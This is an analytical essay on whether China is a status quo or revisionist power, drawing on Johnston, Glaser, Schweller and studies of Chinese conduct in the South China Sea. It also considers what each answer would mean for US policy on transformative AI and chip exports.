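# Is China a status quo or a revisionist power? The evidence, the AI documents and what could settle the question

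## What "status quo" and "revisionist" mean, and why the answer matters for AI

In international relations, a status quo power broadly accepts the existing rules, borders and distribution of power, while a revisionist power wants to change them in important ways. Since the 1990s, as China's economy and armed forces grew, scholars and officials have argued over which label fits it. The first Trump administration's National Security Strategy, in December 2017, listed China and Russia as revisionist powers. The Biden administration's interim guidance of March 2021 dropped the word and called China "more assertive" instead. A 2021 issue brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said most American strategic thinking assumes, without stating it, that the United States faces aggressive, revisionist rivals, and that very little evidence supports this assumption.

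The answer matters for AI because AI may become transformative, meaning that it changes economies and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Such AI would make its owners much stronger, and the United States and its allies can affect how soon China gets it. They can sell or withhold advanced chips, share or guard research, and offer or refuse agreements on how fast to develop AI. Someone who thinks China mainly wants to be left alone will make those choices differently from someone who thinks China wants to run Asia.

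### Where the labels came from

The concern about discontented rising states comes from power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski published in 1958 and tested with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War* (Greve and Levy 2017) summarises the theory as follows. A dominant state uses its power to build political and economic arrangements to its own liking. States that do well under those arrangements support them, while states that do badly mostly lack the strength to object. But economies grow at different rates, and eventually a discontented state becomes strong enough to challenge the arrangements. The risk of a major war is highest around the time this challenger catches up with the dominant state. To measure this, later theorists calculate a state's power by multiplying its gross domestic product by its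 political capacity (roughly, how well its government can put the country's resources to use). They say parity begins when the challenger reaches 80 percent of the leader's power.

The theory depends on whether a rising state is dissatisfied as well as whether it is catching up, because a state that likes the existing order has no reason to fight over it. The theory is weak on dissatisfaction. Researchers have tried to infer it from a state's alliances, its arms spending and even the interest rate on its government bonds. Greve and Levy find fault with all three measures. A contented state will arm if its neighbour arms, and its borrowing costs may rise merely because lenders expect a war. Britain was content with the order in 1914 and in 1939 and fought both times. Greve and Levy ask whether China is dissatisfied and how anyone would know, but they do not attempt a general test. Alastair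 Iain Johnston of Harvard had drawn up a set of indicators for China in 2003, and much of the later debate starts from them.

Steve Chan, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, has a more basic complaint, that people who use the theory assume rising states want change and established ones do not. In *Roundtable XII-2*, DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) reviewed the book in which he makes this argument. According to Chong, Chan found the evidence that China wants to overturn the status quo inconclusive and thought the United States under Donald Trump was more revisionist than China. The reviewers disagreed about how much of the theory survives his criticism, but even J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory, granted that its supporters have not settled how to measure dissatisfaction.

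Power transition theory is also little help in judging how much a dissatisfied state wants. Most scholars turn to Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) for that. Schweller complained that realism, the school that explains world politics mainly by power, had come to assume that every state cares more about keeping what it has than about getting more. He dropped the assumption and put states on a scale. Let x be how much a state will sacrifice to gain things it wants, and y how much it will sacrifice to defend what it already has. The state's interest is x − y, which is negative for a satisfied state and positive for a revisionist one.

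Schweller then named four types of state after animals. Lions will sacrifice a lot to protect what they have but little to add to it; they are usually the great powers that built the existing order. Lambs will sacrifice little for either. Jackals will sacrifice a lot to defend their possessions and even more to extend them, but they avoid risk because they have something to lose, and they follow stronger states in the hope of a share. Italy behaved this way in 1915, when it declared war on its former allies because it expected to gain Austrian territory. Wolves value what they want far more than what they own, and will risk their survival to get it. His examples of wolves include Napoleon and Hitler.

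The distinction between jackals and wolves is useful for thinking about China because both are revisionist but call for very different responses. China would be a jackal, with limited aims, if it wanted only Taiwan and some disputed reefs, and a wolf if it wanted to push the United States out of Asia and would risk a great war to do it.

### Aims, methods and motives

Schweller's definition of a revisionist state is narrower than the everyday one. His revisionists want to change things, will use military force to do it, and expect to gain more from "nonsecurity expansion" than they would lose in a war. A state that seeks new rules through lobbying and lending does not qualify, and strictly, neither does one that invades its neighbour purely out of fear. The definition combines what a state wants to change, how it tries to change it, and why. Two people can agree on every fact about China's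 conduct and still disagree about the label because they are thinking of different parts of the definition.

Oriana Skylar Mastro, a political scientist at Stanford, has tried to separate a state's aims from its methods. APARC's *Problems with Revisionism*, a summary of her work from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, defines outcome intentions as what a state wants to bring about and process intentions as the methods it prefers. In her view, China has revisionist outcome intentions towards international institutions, because it wants them to serve its interests better, but not revisionist process intentions, because it works through the institutions to get its way. A state with both would be a revolutionary power.

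Mastro also cautions that a state's intentions differ from one issue to the next, and even within a single issue, so one word for everything China wants is bound to mislead. She adds that "revisionist" need not mean bad. The United States was revisionist after the Second World War, when it set up most of the institutions that now count as the status quo. She would rather ask whom a given aim hurts. She argues that Chinese control of more of the South China Sea would harm American interests even if China got it without using force. This seems right, and it is a reason to reject the dovish side's habit of treating peaceful methods as proof of modest aims.

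Motive is a separate matter. In *Interpreting the Actions of Giants*, Charles Glaser, a political scientist whose work figures in much of this debate, explains that some states want only to be secure in what they hold, while others want to expand and revise the status quo. He calls the first kind security-seeking and the second kind greedy, a technical term, not an insult, for states that would expand even if they already felt safe. During the Cold War, American hawks and doves disagreed about the Soviet Union's motives. Hawks thought it was highly revisionist, so they wanted more weapons to deter it. Doves thought it was mostly frightened, so they wanted to calm it down. Glaser saw the same split forming over China.

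Frightened states can be revisionist too, so the distinction between greedy and frightened states does not match the one between revisionist and status quo states. In 1894, Japan's leaders regarded China's control over Korea as a threat to their economy and their safety. They had held back through several crises, but went to war once Japan had drawn level with China in power. They won, took Taiwan, and broke up a regional order centred on China that had lasted for centuries. Japan's actions were clearly revisionist, and fear was one of the causes. Greve and Levy also stress Japan's resentment of its place in the Asian hierarchy and its hope that Western governments would recognise it as a great power.

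That mixture may be more common than either pure type. Glaser argued in *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) that many states are both greedy and insecure, that Russia may be a prime example, and that China probably belongs in the same group. A mixed state will press for more even when it is sure its rival means no harm, and it will press harder when it is afraid.

John Mearsheimer's offensive realism would make the distinction between status quo and revisionist powers useless. Offensive realists think any state is safest when it dominates its own region, so even a China that wants only security will try to drive the United States out of Asia once it can. Glaser's 2015 article *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* argues that China can be very secure without doing this, because the Pacific is wide, China is large and rich, and it can build nuclear forces able to retaliate after any attack. In his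 view, regional dominance would add only a little to China's safety and would carry large risks, although he concedes that an American blockade during a war over Taiwan is a real worry for Beijing. A Chinese bid for dominance would therefore be evidence of greed if Glaser is right, but only of growing strength if Mearsheimer is right.

A state's conduct is a poor guide to its motives. Growing strength makes frightened and greedy states alike more willing to press their claims, because doing so becomes less risky. States also sometimes disagree about what the status quo is. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and so sees control of the island as a matter of security, while Washington would see taking it by force as expansion. Glaser judged in 2015 that China's recent behaviour gave grounds for concern but no clear evidence of goals beyond security. Greater power could also change what China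 wants. Mastro argues that a state's current intentions are largely knowable but its future ones are less so, because it has yet to form them.

### Whose motives

Glaser's theory treats each state as a single rational actor, which he admits is inaccurate. In China's case the actor that matters most is the Chinese Communist Party, which has ruled since 1949 and permits no opposition. The Party's top leaders set policy, and the State Council (the government's cabinet) and the ministries carry it out. Xi Jinping has led the Party as general secretary since 2012 and began a third five-year term in 2022. He is also president, a weaker post, and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army. Unlike most national armed forces, the People's Liberation Army belongs to the Party rather than the state. Its soldiers swear to obey the Party's leadership, and political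 officers serve alongside commanders to make sure they do.

Beijing counts the Party's hold on power among its core interests, the matters on which it says it will not compromise, alongside sovereignty and Taiwan. Party leaders may therefore see foreign support for Chinese dissidents as a security threat, even when China faces no military threat. Aaron Friedberg of Princeton includes the regime's wish to stay in power among his reasons for expecting China to seek dominance in East Asia. Glaser worried that nationalist feeling among the elite and the public could push China's leaders into tougher policies than they would choose for themselves, or stop them from backing down in a crisis.

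### What each diagnosis implies

The standard advice for dealing with a greedy state, which Glaser sets out in Foreign Affairs, is that the United States should deter it by building up military advantages, making its resolve plain, and using economic and political policy to weaken it. Against a frightened state, the same steps can backfire because of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other arms in turn and both end up worse off. Defensive weapons, some restraint, and negotiated limits on forces are the better course with a frightened state. Using either policy on the wrong kind of state can lead to war. Robert Jervis described both situations in the 1970s, and MIT Seminar XXI, a programme for American national security officials, summarises them as the deterrence model and the spiral model.

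If Washington mistakes a frightened China for a greedy one, it may respond in ways that China sees as hostile. Glaser's example is the Obama administration's "pivot", which moved more American forces to East Asia in response to China's military growth. China thought the forces already there were ample for their stated purpose, so it saw the extra ones as a sign of hostility. Each side then had new but weak evidence that the other was aggressive. Such mistakes can also keep countries from signing agreements that would help both. In the later Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union each began putting several warheads on a single missile in the hope of greater security. This left American land-based missiles more vulnerable, and Glaser thinks both countries would have been safer if neither had done it.

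Britain made the opposite mistake at Munich in September 1938, when it agreed to let Hitler take the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia. Within six months he had occupied most of the rest of the country, and a year after the agreement he was at war with Poland. Glaser explains how conceding territory can strengthen a rival whose aims go further than one hoped. The concession may add to the rival's wealth or resources, give it better ground from which to attack, or free the troops it had kept for the disputed area. It may also persuade the rival that the other side will not defend its remaining interests. But Glaser allows that concessions can work when a greedy state has limited aims, because it can get what it wants, stop, and become a security-seeker.

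Graefrath (2026), in *Accommodation*, goes further. He wrote it for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours American restraint, three months after Trump met Xi in Beijing and critics had accused Trump of appeasement over Taiwan. He argues that Hitler was a rare case, that most rivals want either the status quo or some limited change to it, and that conquest seldom yields the resources for further conquest now that economies depend on knowledge more than land. He accepts that nobody can be certain of a rival's aims, but argues that the known downsides of confrontation often outweigh the risk of being wrong. This is a fair corrective to reflexive comparisons with Munich, but it relies heavily on averages, which cannot show whether a particular state is one of the rare aggressive ones. Specialists disagree even about Taiwan, the case they know best. Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024),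 in *Scared Strait*, rejected three other scholars' claim that the Taiwan dispute is a security dilemma.

The same logic applies to AI, though none of this work is about it. Consider an offer to sell China advanced chips freely, or to share the gains from transformative AI. A security-seeking China should become calmer as it grows richer and surer of its defences, because it has more to lose and less to fear. A greedy China would use the same wealth and AI systems to build the forces it needs to expand. Graefrath's reassuring point about conquest is not much help here, since a state can gain from chips and AI models without conquering anything. There is also an intermediate case in which China feels safe at home but wants Taiwan, and wealth will not satisfy that aim.

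The two diagnoses lead to different AI policies. Someone who thinks China is greedy will want to keep the American lead, restrict chips, guard the most capable models from theft, and distrust any agreement China could secretly break. Someone who thinks China is frightened will look for mutual limits, inspections, a slower pace, and credible promises that whichever country develops the most powerful AI first will not use it to subdue the other. If the United States treats China as greedy when it is frightened, it starts or speeds up a race that neither country needed and leaves less time to make the systems safe. It also gives a frightened nuclear power reason to act before it falls too far behind. Greve and Levy note that a declining state may have cause to strike while it is still stronger, and in a contest over AI either country might see itself in that position. If the United States treats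 China as frightened when it is greedy, it helps a hostile state gain an advantage that the United States may never be able to reverse.

AI could also weaken the case for optimism. Glaser is confident that both countries can be safe because an ocean separates them and their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. An AI system that could find and track the other side's missiles and submarines would make those forces less likely to survive. The two countries would then have good reason to fear each other, even if both wanted only security.

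If China is a mixed state, neither deterrence nor reassurance is safe alone, and each can undermine the other. The firmness needed to deter China adds to its fear, and the restraint needed to reassure it may tempt it to expand. A costly signal would help, meaning an act that a state with limited aims would find much easier to take than a state with expansive aims would. Glaser built his 2015 proposal around that idea. The United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan, and China in return would settle its disputes in the South and East China Seas and formally accept a long-term American military role in the region. A China bent on dominating Asia would find those terms hard to accept, so its answer would be evidence of its aims. Even so, Glaser called the choice between this bargain and the alternatives a close one.

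## Johnston's 2003 test of China's conduct

Alastair Iain Johnston's indicators came out of an American policy debate that ran through the 1990s over whether to contain China or engage it. According to the political scientist Christopher Layne, some supporters of containment wanted to use American influence to make Beijing liberalise its politics, while the Clinton administration hoped that trade and membership of multilateral institutions would induce China to behave responsibly. In 2000 Condoleezza Rice, then advising George W. Bush's presidential campaign, wrote in Foreign Affairs that China was not a status quo power, because it wanted to alter Asia's balance of power in its favour.

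Johnston (2003), in *Is China a Status Quo Power?*, was answering a growing number of sceptics like Rice, who saw China as an increasing source of instability. But he had a complaint about the engagers too. To talk of bringing China into the international community is to assume that it is still outside. Neither camp had said what a state would have to do to count as revisionist, and so neither had checked whether China was doing it. Johnston therefore proposed five questions that one could ask about any state:

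1. How far does it join the institutions that regulate relations between states?
2. Once it has joined, does it break their rules?
3. If it obeys the rules for now, does it try to change them in ways that would defeat the institution's purpose?
4. Do its leaders clearly want a radical redistribution of power in the world?
5. Do they act on that wish, and treat military force as a main tool for achieving it?

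The questions run roughly from mild to severe signs of revisionism. A state may stay out of institutions only because it is isolated or poor. Rice and other hawks had in mind a state that arms itself to overturn the distribution of power. Only the last question comes close to Schweller's definition of a revisionist, which requires a willingness to use force.

### What he found

China had changed most in its membership of institutions. In the mid-1960s it belonged to almost no intergovernmental organisations, and the government in Taipei held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. By the late 1990s, on Johnston's figures, China had about 80 percent as many memberships as the states he compared it with, and more than expected for a country at its income level. It had also joined most arms control agreements. Johnston and Michael Swaine, then at the RAND Corporation, an American research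 institute, had earlier calculated that in 1970 China had signed only 10 to 20 percent of the agreements open to it, but by 1996 it had signed 85 to 90 percent.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, dates the start of China's turn towards multilateral security bodies to the years just after 1989, when the Cold War was ending and Beijing wanted a diplomatic way out of the isolation that followed the killings around Tiananmen Square. China therefore had a selfish reason to join. Most states join organisations for selfish reasons, so this doesn't make China's membership a sham, but a high membership count is weak evidence of whether its leaders liked the order they were joining.

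Whether China broke the rules was harder to judge, partly because it is often unclear what the rules are. Johnston doubted that there was a single international community with agreed norms, so he examined five fields separately.

China was, if anything, conservative on sovereignty. It defended the old principle that what a government does inside its borders is its own business. The pressure for change came from Western governments, which had bombed Serbia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's authorisation. On trade, China was moving towards the prevailing rules. Its average tariff fell from above 40 percent in 1992 to below 20 percent by the end of the decade, and it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Johnston wrote too soon afterwards to judge how well China would keep the promises it made to join.

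China had a good record of joining arms control treaties, but its record in practice was more mixed. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear test explosions, in 1996. American officials complained throughout the 1990s about Chinese missile and nuclear exports to Pakistan and Iran. Johnston distinguished between breaking a treaty and breaking a promise made to Washington. Most of the serious complaints concerned such promises, including China's pledge to follow the guidelines of a missile export group it did not belong to. The distinction is fair for judging whether China accepts international rules, but it is less reassuring about whether China keeps its word.

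China did worst on self-determination and human rights. It refused Tibet and Xinjiang any right to secede and claimed Taiwan, whatever the people living there wanted. But international law has never made clear which groups may secede, and few governments welcome secession from their own territory. China had signed the two main United Nations human rights covenants and ratified the one on economic and social rights. It had not ratified the one on civil and political rights, and it plainly violated many of the freedoms which that covenant protects. Johnston did not deny this, but he argued that a state can badly violate international norms in one field and largely follow them in others. He also argued that someone who calls China revisionist because of its human rights abuses means something different from someone who uses the word to say that China wants to run Asia.

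Johnston found little sign that China was obeying institutions' rules while trying to defeat their purpose. Human rights is again the case that fits least well. Through most of the 1990s, Chinese diplomats used a procedural motion at the UN Commission on Human Rights to prevent votes on resolutions about China. The rules allowed the motion, but it kept the commission from doing its job, at least where China was concerned. In the economic institutions, which mattered more to the balance of power, China had mostly accepted the existing rules, though it also had little influence to change them.

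To judge whether China's leaders wanted a radical redistribution of power, Johnston looked at how they talked about it. They often called for a "multipolar" world, with several centres of power instead of a single superpower, and many Americans took this as a declared plan to end American dominance. Johnston was more cautious, because Chinese leaders usually described multipolarity as a historical trend and many Chinese analysts conceded that American dominance would last a long time. Talk of multipolarity was also accompanied by talk of globalisation, which presented the existing economy as something China could profit from.

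China's behaviour also did not look much like an organised effort to overturn American power. Its military spending was rising fast but took a modest share of the economy, and the forces it was buying seemed designed mostly for a fight over Taiwan. It had a partnership with Russia but no alliance against the United States, and it was not working hard to break up America's alliances in Asia. Johnston had found in an earlier study, *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (1998), that China got into more military disputes than most major powers, although fewer than the United States, and that it tended to use a good deal of violence in them. But most of those disputes were over territory, and they had become rarer as China's borders became more settled.

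Johnston argued that the evidence made it hard to call China clearly revisionist. In his view, China was more involved in international institutions, and more cooperative within them, than it had ever been, and the evidence on whether it was trying to undermine American dominance was unclear. He did not claim to have shown that China was satisfied. According to the journal's own summary, which is even more cautious, the evidence pointed to a status quo orientation "in some cases". People on both sides have since cited the article as though it had reached a clear conclusion.

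A comparison with the United States might have made Johnston's verdict easier to interpret, because a score for China alone does not show whether other great powers would have done better. In the two years before his article appeared, the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and withdrawn its signature from the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Chan, Hu and He later compared the two countries directly in *Discerning states' revisionist and status-quo orientations* (2019), using official statements, participation in institutions and agreements, and votes at the United Nations. They concluded that their results challenge the common belief that a rising state tends to be revisionist while the dominant one always defends the order. The comparison helps in assessing the charge of hypocrisy but is less useful for predicting Chinese behaviour, because the dominant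 state may break rules for its own reasons while a rising one keeps them because it has to.

### Taiwan and the danger of suspicion

Taiwan was the main exception to Johnston's picture, as the place where China was most likely to use force and the main reason for its military build-up. His earlier study begins with the exercises China held in the Taiwan Strait in 1995 and 1996, and reports that many internal Chinese assessments were quite frank about the costs. The exercises had won votes for Lee Teng-hui, the Taiwanese leader Beijing wanted to weaken, and had alarmed China's neighbours. But Johnston thought a war over the island could start even if China had no larger ambitions. Beijing believed it was preventing a permanent separation, Taipei and Washington believed they were deterring an attack, and each side saw the other's precautions as preparations to change the status quo.

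Johnston also worried that if Americans decided China was revisionist and acted accordingly, Chinese leaders would have more reason to see the United States as an enemy, and those who favoured cooperation would lose influence at home. This goes further than the ordinary security dilemma, because China's aims themselves might change, and a fairly content country might come to want what the hawks had always said it wanted. If he was right, a more hostile China in later years would not show that the hawks had been right in 2003.

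### Where Chinese leaders went

Scott Kastner and Phillip Saunders tried a different test in *Is China a Status Quo or Revisionist State?* (2012). Foreign travel takes up a leader's limited time in a way that a speech does not, so the choice of destinations should reveal something about the government's priorities. Kastner and Saunders compiled the foreign trips of China's presidents and premiers from 1998 to 2008, then tested statistically whether the pattern better fitted a status quo or a revisionist China. A government building a coalition against the United States, for instance, should pay unusual attention to states on bad terms with Washington, while one chiefly concerned with growth and regional stability should favour large economies and nearby countries. The travel fitted a status quo China better overall, with some exceptions.

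The design is clever, but its results depend heavily on how one interprets the purpose of a trip. Li's *Dealing with the Dragon* also uses the travel of Chinese leaders, and treats visits to countries outside the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich states, as a measure of China's strategic competition with the United States. Li argues that Beijing welcomes American engagement while building partnerships with the developing world that signal its dissatisfaction with a Western-dominated order. Li therefore counts a visit to Brazil or South Africa as competition, although its purpose might equally be to secure iron ore. Leaders also have little choice about some trips, since summits have fixed hosts and a state visit needs an invitation. A government planning to challenge the United States in twenty years would still have good reason to send its president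 to Washington in the meantime.

### The possibility that China was biding its time

Johnston's test has the same difficulty. A weak state with large ambitions may behave just like a satisfied one because it is not yet strong enough to do anything else. Deng Xiaoping, who led China through the 1980s, is supposed to have advised his successors to hide China's capabilities and bide its time. The phrase can also mean something closer to keeping a low profile, and scholars disagree about how much cunning it implies. The objection holds under either translation, because China had incentives to be agreeable in 2003.

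In RAND's *Interpreting China's Grand Strategy* (2000), Swaine and Tellis had already described such a policy, which they called "calculative". China would concentrate on economic growth, modernise its armed forces, stay on decent terms with the United States, avoid using force over its territorial claims where it could, and join international regimes when that benefited it. They expected this to last until at least 2015 or 2020, and thought a chaotic, a cooperative or an assertive China might follow. A China heading towards any of these outcomes would have scored much the same on Johnston's questions in 2003.

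The problem is worst for the question about membership, because a weak state gives up little by joining an institution and gains loans, markets and respectability. Membership may even help it mount a later challenge. Goddard (2018), in *Embedded Revisionism*, treats institutions as networks and argues that a state's position in them affects the resources it can use to pursue its aims, including revisionist ones. *The U.S. and China are playing a dangerous game. What comes next?*, a newspaper article from the same year, applies that reasoning to China and concludes that membership is unlikely to restrain it. Obeying the rules is not much better evidence, because a weak state that breaks them is easy to punish. A state without influence cannot rewrite an institution's rules, a prudent leader does not announce a plan to overturn the balance of power, and a country with an outdated navy does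 not try to seize an island a hundred miles offshore.

China's good score on Johnston's test is strong evidence that it was satisfied only if an ambitious but weak China would have been unlikely to score as well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone in 2003 thought the two equally likely, and that a satisfied China had a 90 percent chance of scoring as well as it did. If an ambitious but weak China had a 70 percent chance, the score should raise that person's confidence in a satisfied China from 50 percent to only about 56 percent. If an ambitious but weak China had only a 20 percent chance, the same score should raise that confidence to about 82 percent.

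*A field guide for the jungle*, a doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, suggests that Johnston might have done better to add territory to his list. The dissertation checks six possible signs of a state's motives against the rise of the United States, Japan, Germany and Russia between the 1860s and 1941, and finds that the revisionists were more likely to have concrete territorial ambitions and expansionist ideologies. Four countries is a small sample, but a weak state often declares a territorial claim long before it can enforce it, so claims are harder to hide than a general wish for power. China's record on this measure was mixed. It had settled most of its land borders, and M. Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology documented in 2005 that it had often done so by giving up part of what it had claimed. But it had not given up its claim to Taiwan or its claims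 in the South China Sea.

Rice and the other sceptics had said that China was already revisionist, and Johnston was entitled to test that claim. The objection that China's good behaviour is itself part of the plan is a different claim. It risks being untestable, because if cooperation and defiance both count as signs of ambition, no Chinese conduct could count against it. Some of China's cooperation also left it at a disadvantage. When it stopped nuclear testing in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests, against more than a thousand by the United States, so the ban preserved a large American advantage in knowledge about warhead design. A state planning to challenge the United States would have found that harder to accept than a state content with a small deterrent. Joining the World Trade Organization is weaker evidence because, although it hurt many state-owned firms, it also made China much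 richer, which would suit an ambitious state.

The objection also assumes that China had a settled aim to conceal and that later leaders would keep it. Legro (2007), in *What China Will Want*, accepted that China looked like a status quo power and asked whether it would remain one. He argued that this depends largely on which ideas about foreign policy prevail inside the country. Such ideas strengthen some domestic groups against others and set the expectations by which people judge whether a policy has worked. China would tend to keep cooperating if it did well from it, but might turn to a different idea if cooperation disappointed and an alternative was available. On this account, nobody in 2003 could have discovered what China would want in 2020, because its leaders had not yet decided.

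The reply works against the claim that China was openly revisionist in 2003, but much less well against the worry that it would become so once it was strong. That worry matters most for transformative AI, which could increase a country's power faster than trade ever did. If it is right, China's scores should get worse as its power grows. Johnston returned to the evidence in a 2013 article on China's supposed new assertiveness and a 2019 one on its record in different parts of the international order. But even a clear decline in the scores would have several possible causes. China might have been hiding its aims all along. It might have had the same limited aims throughout and only now have the means to pursue them, as Glaser would expect of a frightened state as well as a greedy one. Or, as Johnston feared, years of mutual suspicion might have changed what it wanted.

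## The South China Sea and the argument over assertiveness

China's conduct has hardened more visibly in the South China Sea than almost anywhere else since Johnston's first test. China claims the sea's islands and reefs, along with poorly defined rights over most of its waters. Chinese maps mark the area with a broken "nine-dash line". The Republic of China published the first version of the line in 1947, before it lost the civil war and moved to Taiwan. China holds all of the Paracel Islands in the north, which Vietnam also claims. In the south, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia, Taiwan and China each hold some of the Spratly Islands. Since 2012, China has also controlled Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reef about 120 nautical miles from the Philippine island of Luzon. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China ratified in 1996, a state's rights at sea depend on the land it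 owns. A coast or a habitable island gives its owner a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and an exclusive economic zone of up to 200, in which the owner controls fishing and drilling. A rock that cannot support people gives only the 12 miles, and a reef that is under water at high tide normally gives nothing. The convention has no rules on who owns an island.

### Seven episodes from 2009 and 2010

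In 2010 American journalists and scholars began calling China "assertive" far more often than before. Many believed the 2008 financial crisis had convinced China's leaders that the United States was in decline and that they could now challenge it. Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, complained that few of these writers had defined the word or compared 2010 with earlier years. He inferred from their usage that assertive diplomacy means explicitly threatening another state with costs that are "clearly higher than before". By this definition, a government that repeats an old threat is not newly assertive.

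China had done worse in earlier years. It fired missiles during exercises near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade, it let students pelt the American embassy in Beijing with rocks and bottles. In 2001 it held the crew of an American surveillance plane for more than a week to extract an apology. Johnston also found that the number of articles mentioning sovereignty in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, rose in 2009 and 2010 but stayed below the levels that followed those earlier crises.

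He then went through the seven episodes that commentators cited most often.

| Episode | Johnston's reading |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen climate conference, December 2009 | China refused binding limits on its emissions, as it had since the early 1990s |
| American arms sales to Taiwan, January 2010 | Mostly the usual protest; a threat to punish the arms companies was new, but he found no sign that China carried it out |
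| The Dalai Lama's visit to Washington, February 2010 | Slightly milder than China's protest in 2007 |
| Report that China had called the South China Sea a "core interest", March 2010 | Probably false, although China's conduct at sea did become tougher |
| Plan to send an American aircraft carrier to the Yellow Sea, July 2010 | A general took a hard line first and the foreign ministry followed, perhaps through poor coordination |
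| Japan's detention of a Chinese fishing captain, September 2010 | A harsh but probably predictable response to an unusual event |
| North Korea's shelling of a South Korean island, November 2010 | China urged restraint on all sides, as it usually did |

The "core interest" story began with a *New York Times* article in April 2010. Citing one unnamed American official, it reported that Chinese officials had told two senior Americans that the South China Sea was a core interest on a par with Taiwan and Tibet. This would have meant that China had given up on negotiating. Johnston searched for the article's distinctive wording and traced at least 36 percent of later American news coverage of the claim, and at least 51 percent of the blogs, to this story. Yet one of the two Americans, Jeffrey Bader, later wrote that no Chinese official at the meeting had said it. Hillary Clinton, then secretary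 of state, said publicly that a senior Chinese official had told her the same thing in May 2010. Johnston could only answer that he knew of no record of it and that she might have misremembered. Beijing was slow to correct the story, partly because it feared looking soft to nationalists and partly to keep the option of declaring the sea a core interest later.

The fishing captain had rammed Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan sent his crew home but began legal proceedings against him. Chinese officials said Japan had always released such people quickly. The demands for his release came first from the Chinese embassy and, over two weeks, from higher levels up to the premier, in harsher language at each step. China cancelled official meetings and arrested four Japanese citizens, but also acted to prevent large anti-Japanese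 protests.

Newspapers reported that China had also stopped selling Japan rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. Johnston agreed that an embargo would count as newly assertive, so he checked Japan's customs figures for six categories of rare earths at four ports. An order from Beijing should have cut imports everywhere at once, but the figures for different ports mostly did not rise and fall together. Between August and September, imports rose in 46 percent of the port-and-category combinations, but this is weak evidence because the reported embargo began only on 21 September. Between September and October, when an embargo should have shown up, only 17 percent rose. Johnston concluded that any embargo was "very ragged" and that the press had claimed more than it could show. The October figures are more compatible with a partial embargo than his argument suggests.

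Johnston made an exception for the maritime disputes. China had sent more patrols into the South China Sea, taken more risks to protect its fishing boats and pushed back harder against other countries' claims. Some of this was a response to other countries' actions, including a 2009 Philippine law that claimed Scarborough Shoal. Johnston warned against treating the sea as typical of Chinese foreign policy, since a state can become tougher on one issue without changing its policy on others. In 2010 China supported tougher United Nations sanctions on Iran and voted with the United States 98 percent of the time in the Security Council. The voting figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Council passes most of its resolutions unanimously.

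### Was the definition too narrow?

Chen and Pu (2014), in *Debating China's Assertiveness*, welcomed Johnston's study but thought his definition was too narrow and that he underestimated the significance of the change in China's foreign policy. A country can become more confident and more active without threatening anyone. Jerdén (2014), in *The Assertive China Narrative*, agreed with Johnston that the popular story was wrong, and referred readers to Chen and Pu for a classification of assertiveness.

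Johnston's article reasonably defends its narrower definition of "assertive". He knew that some scholars used the word for constructive activism, but the commentators whose claims he was testing plainly meant that China had become more threatening. A broader definition may describe China better without making those commentators right. It is also so broad that it can cover almost anything an active government does.

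Friedberg, who thinks China seeks dominance in East Asia, objected to the conclusion in *The Sources of Chinese Conduct*. He listed a brash new tone in Chinese statements, an internal debate about abandoning Deng's advice to bide time, stronger reactions over Taiwan and the Dalai Lama, more displays of military power, and a much greater willingness to use threats and force at sea. He summarised Johnston as saying that China's behaviour was neither especially new nor especially assertive. This is a little unfair, since Johnston had accepted the last and most serious item. Johnston also had answers to some of the others. He argued that the advocates of a bolder policy had not won the internal debate, and in December 2010 the leadership authorised an essay by its senior foreign policy official, Dai Bingguo, that reaffirmed Deng's approach.

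Johnston is more convincing than his opponents about 2010, but his conclusion covers little more than that year. He noted himself that China's response in 2012, when the Japanese government bought some of the Senkakus from private owners, met his definition of new assertiveness. His definition also works better for statements than for construction. If China builds a harbour on an empty reef, it makes no explicit threat, but it leaves every other claimant worse off.

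### A record going back to 1970

Andrew Chubb, a political scientist at Lancaster University, designed a measure that would catch the harbour. Chubb (2021), in *Measuring state behavior in maritime and territorial disputes*, defines assertiveness as statements and behaviour that strengthen a state's position in a dispute. That position has three parts: the state's administrative presence in the area, its ability to secure its interests there by force, and its ability to sustain its claim in international law. He sorts assertive acts into four types, in rising order of danger:

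1. Declarative acts, such as official statements, diplomatic notes and domestic laws.
2. Demonstrative acts, in which the state behaves as the area's administrator without confronting anyone, for instance by patrolling, surveying or building.
3. Coercive acts, which threaten or impose punishment, such as ramming a ship or blocking an oil survey.
4. The use of force, meaning a military attack or the direct seizure of a disputed place.

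Chubb assigned any act that fit several types to the highest one. Chubb then searched each year from 1970 to 2015 for cases where China acted in a new way, more often or over a wider area, and found 132 such changes.

Newspapers are a poor source for this kind of count. The world's press hardly noticed when China took six Spratly reefs in 1988, but today it routinely reports the use of water cannon. A count based on press reports would therefore show China becoming more assertive even if its behaviour had not changed. Chubb relied heavily on material that Chinese officials wrote for one another, including chronologies for internal circulation, advisory reports and the yearbooks of maritime agencies. These usually portray China as the victim, so any assertive Chinese act they record very probably happened, and probably with the approval of higher authorities.

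China became more assertive in some way in all but four of those years, and the last exception was 1990. The usual pace was just under two changes a year, but there were four surges, beginning in 1973, 1987, 1992 and 2007. China kept most of what it added in each surge, so it began the next from a stronger position.

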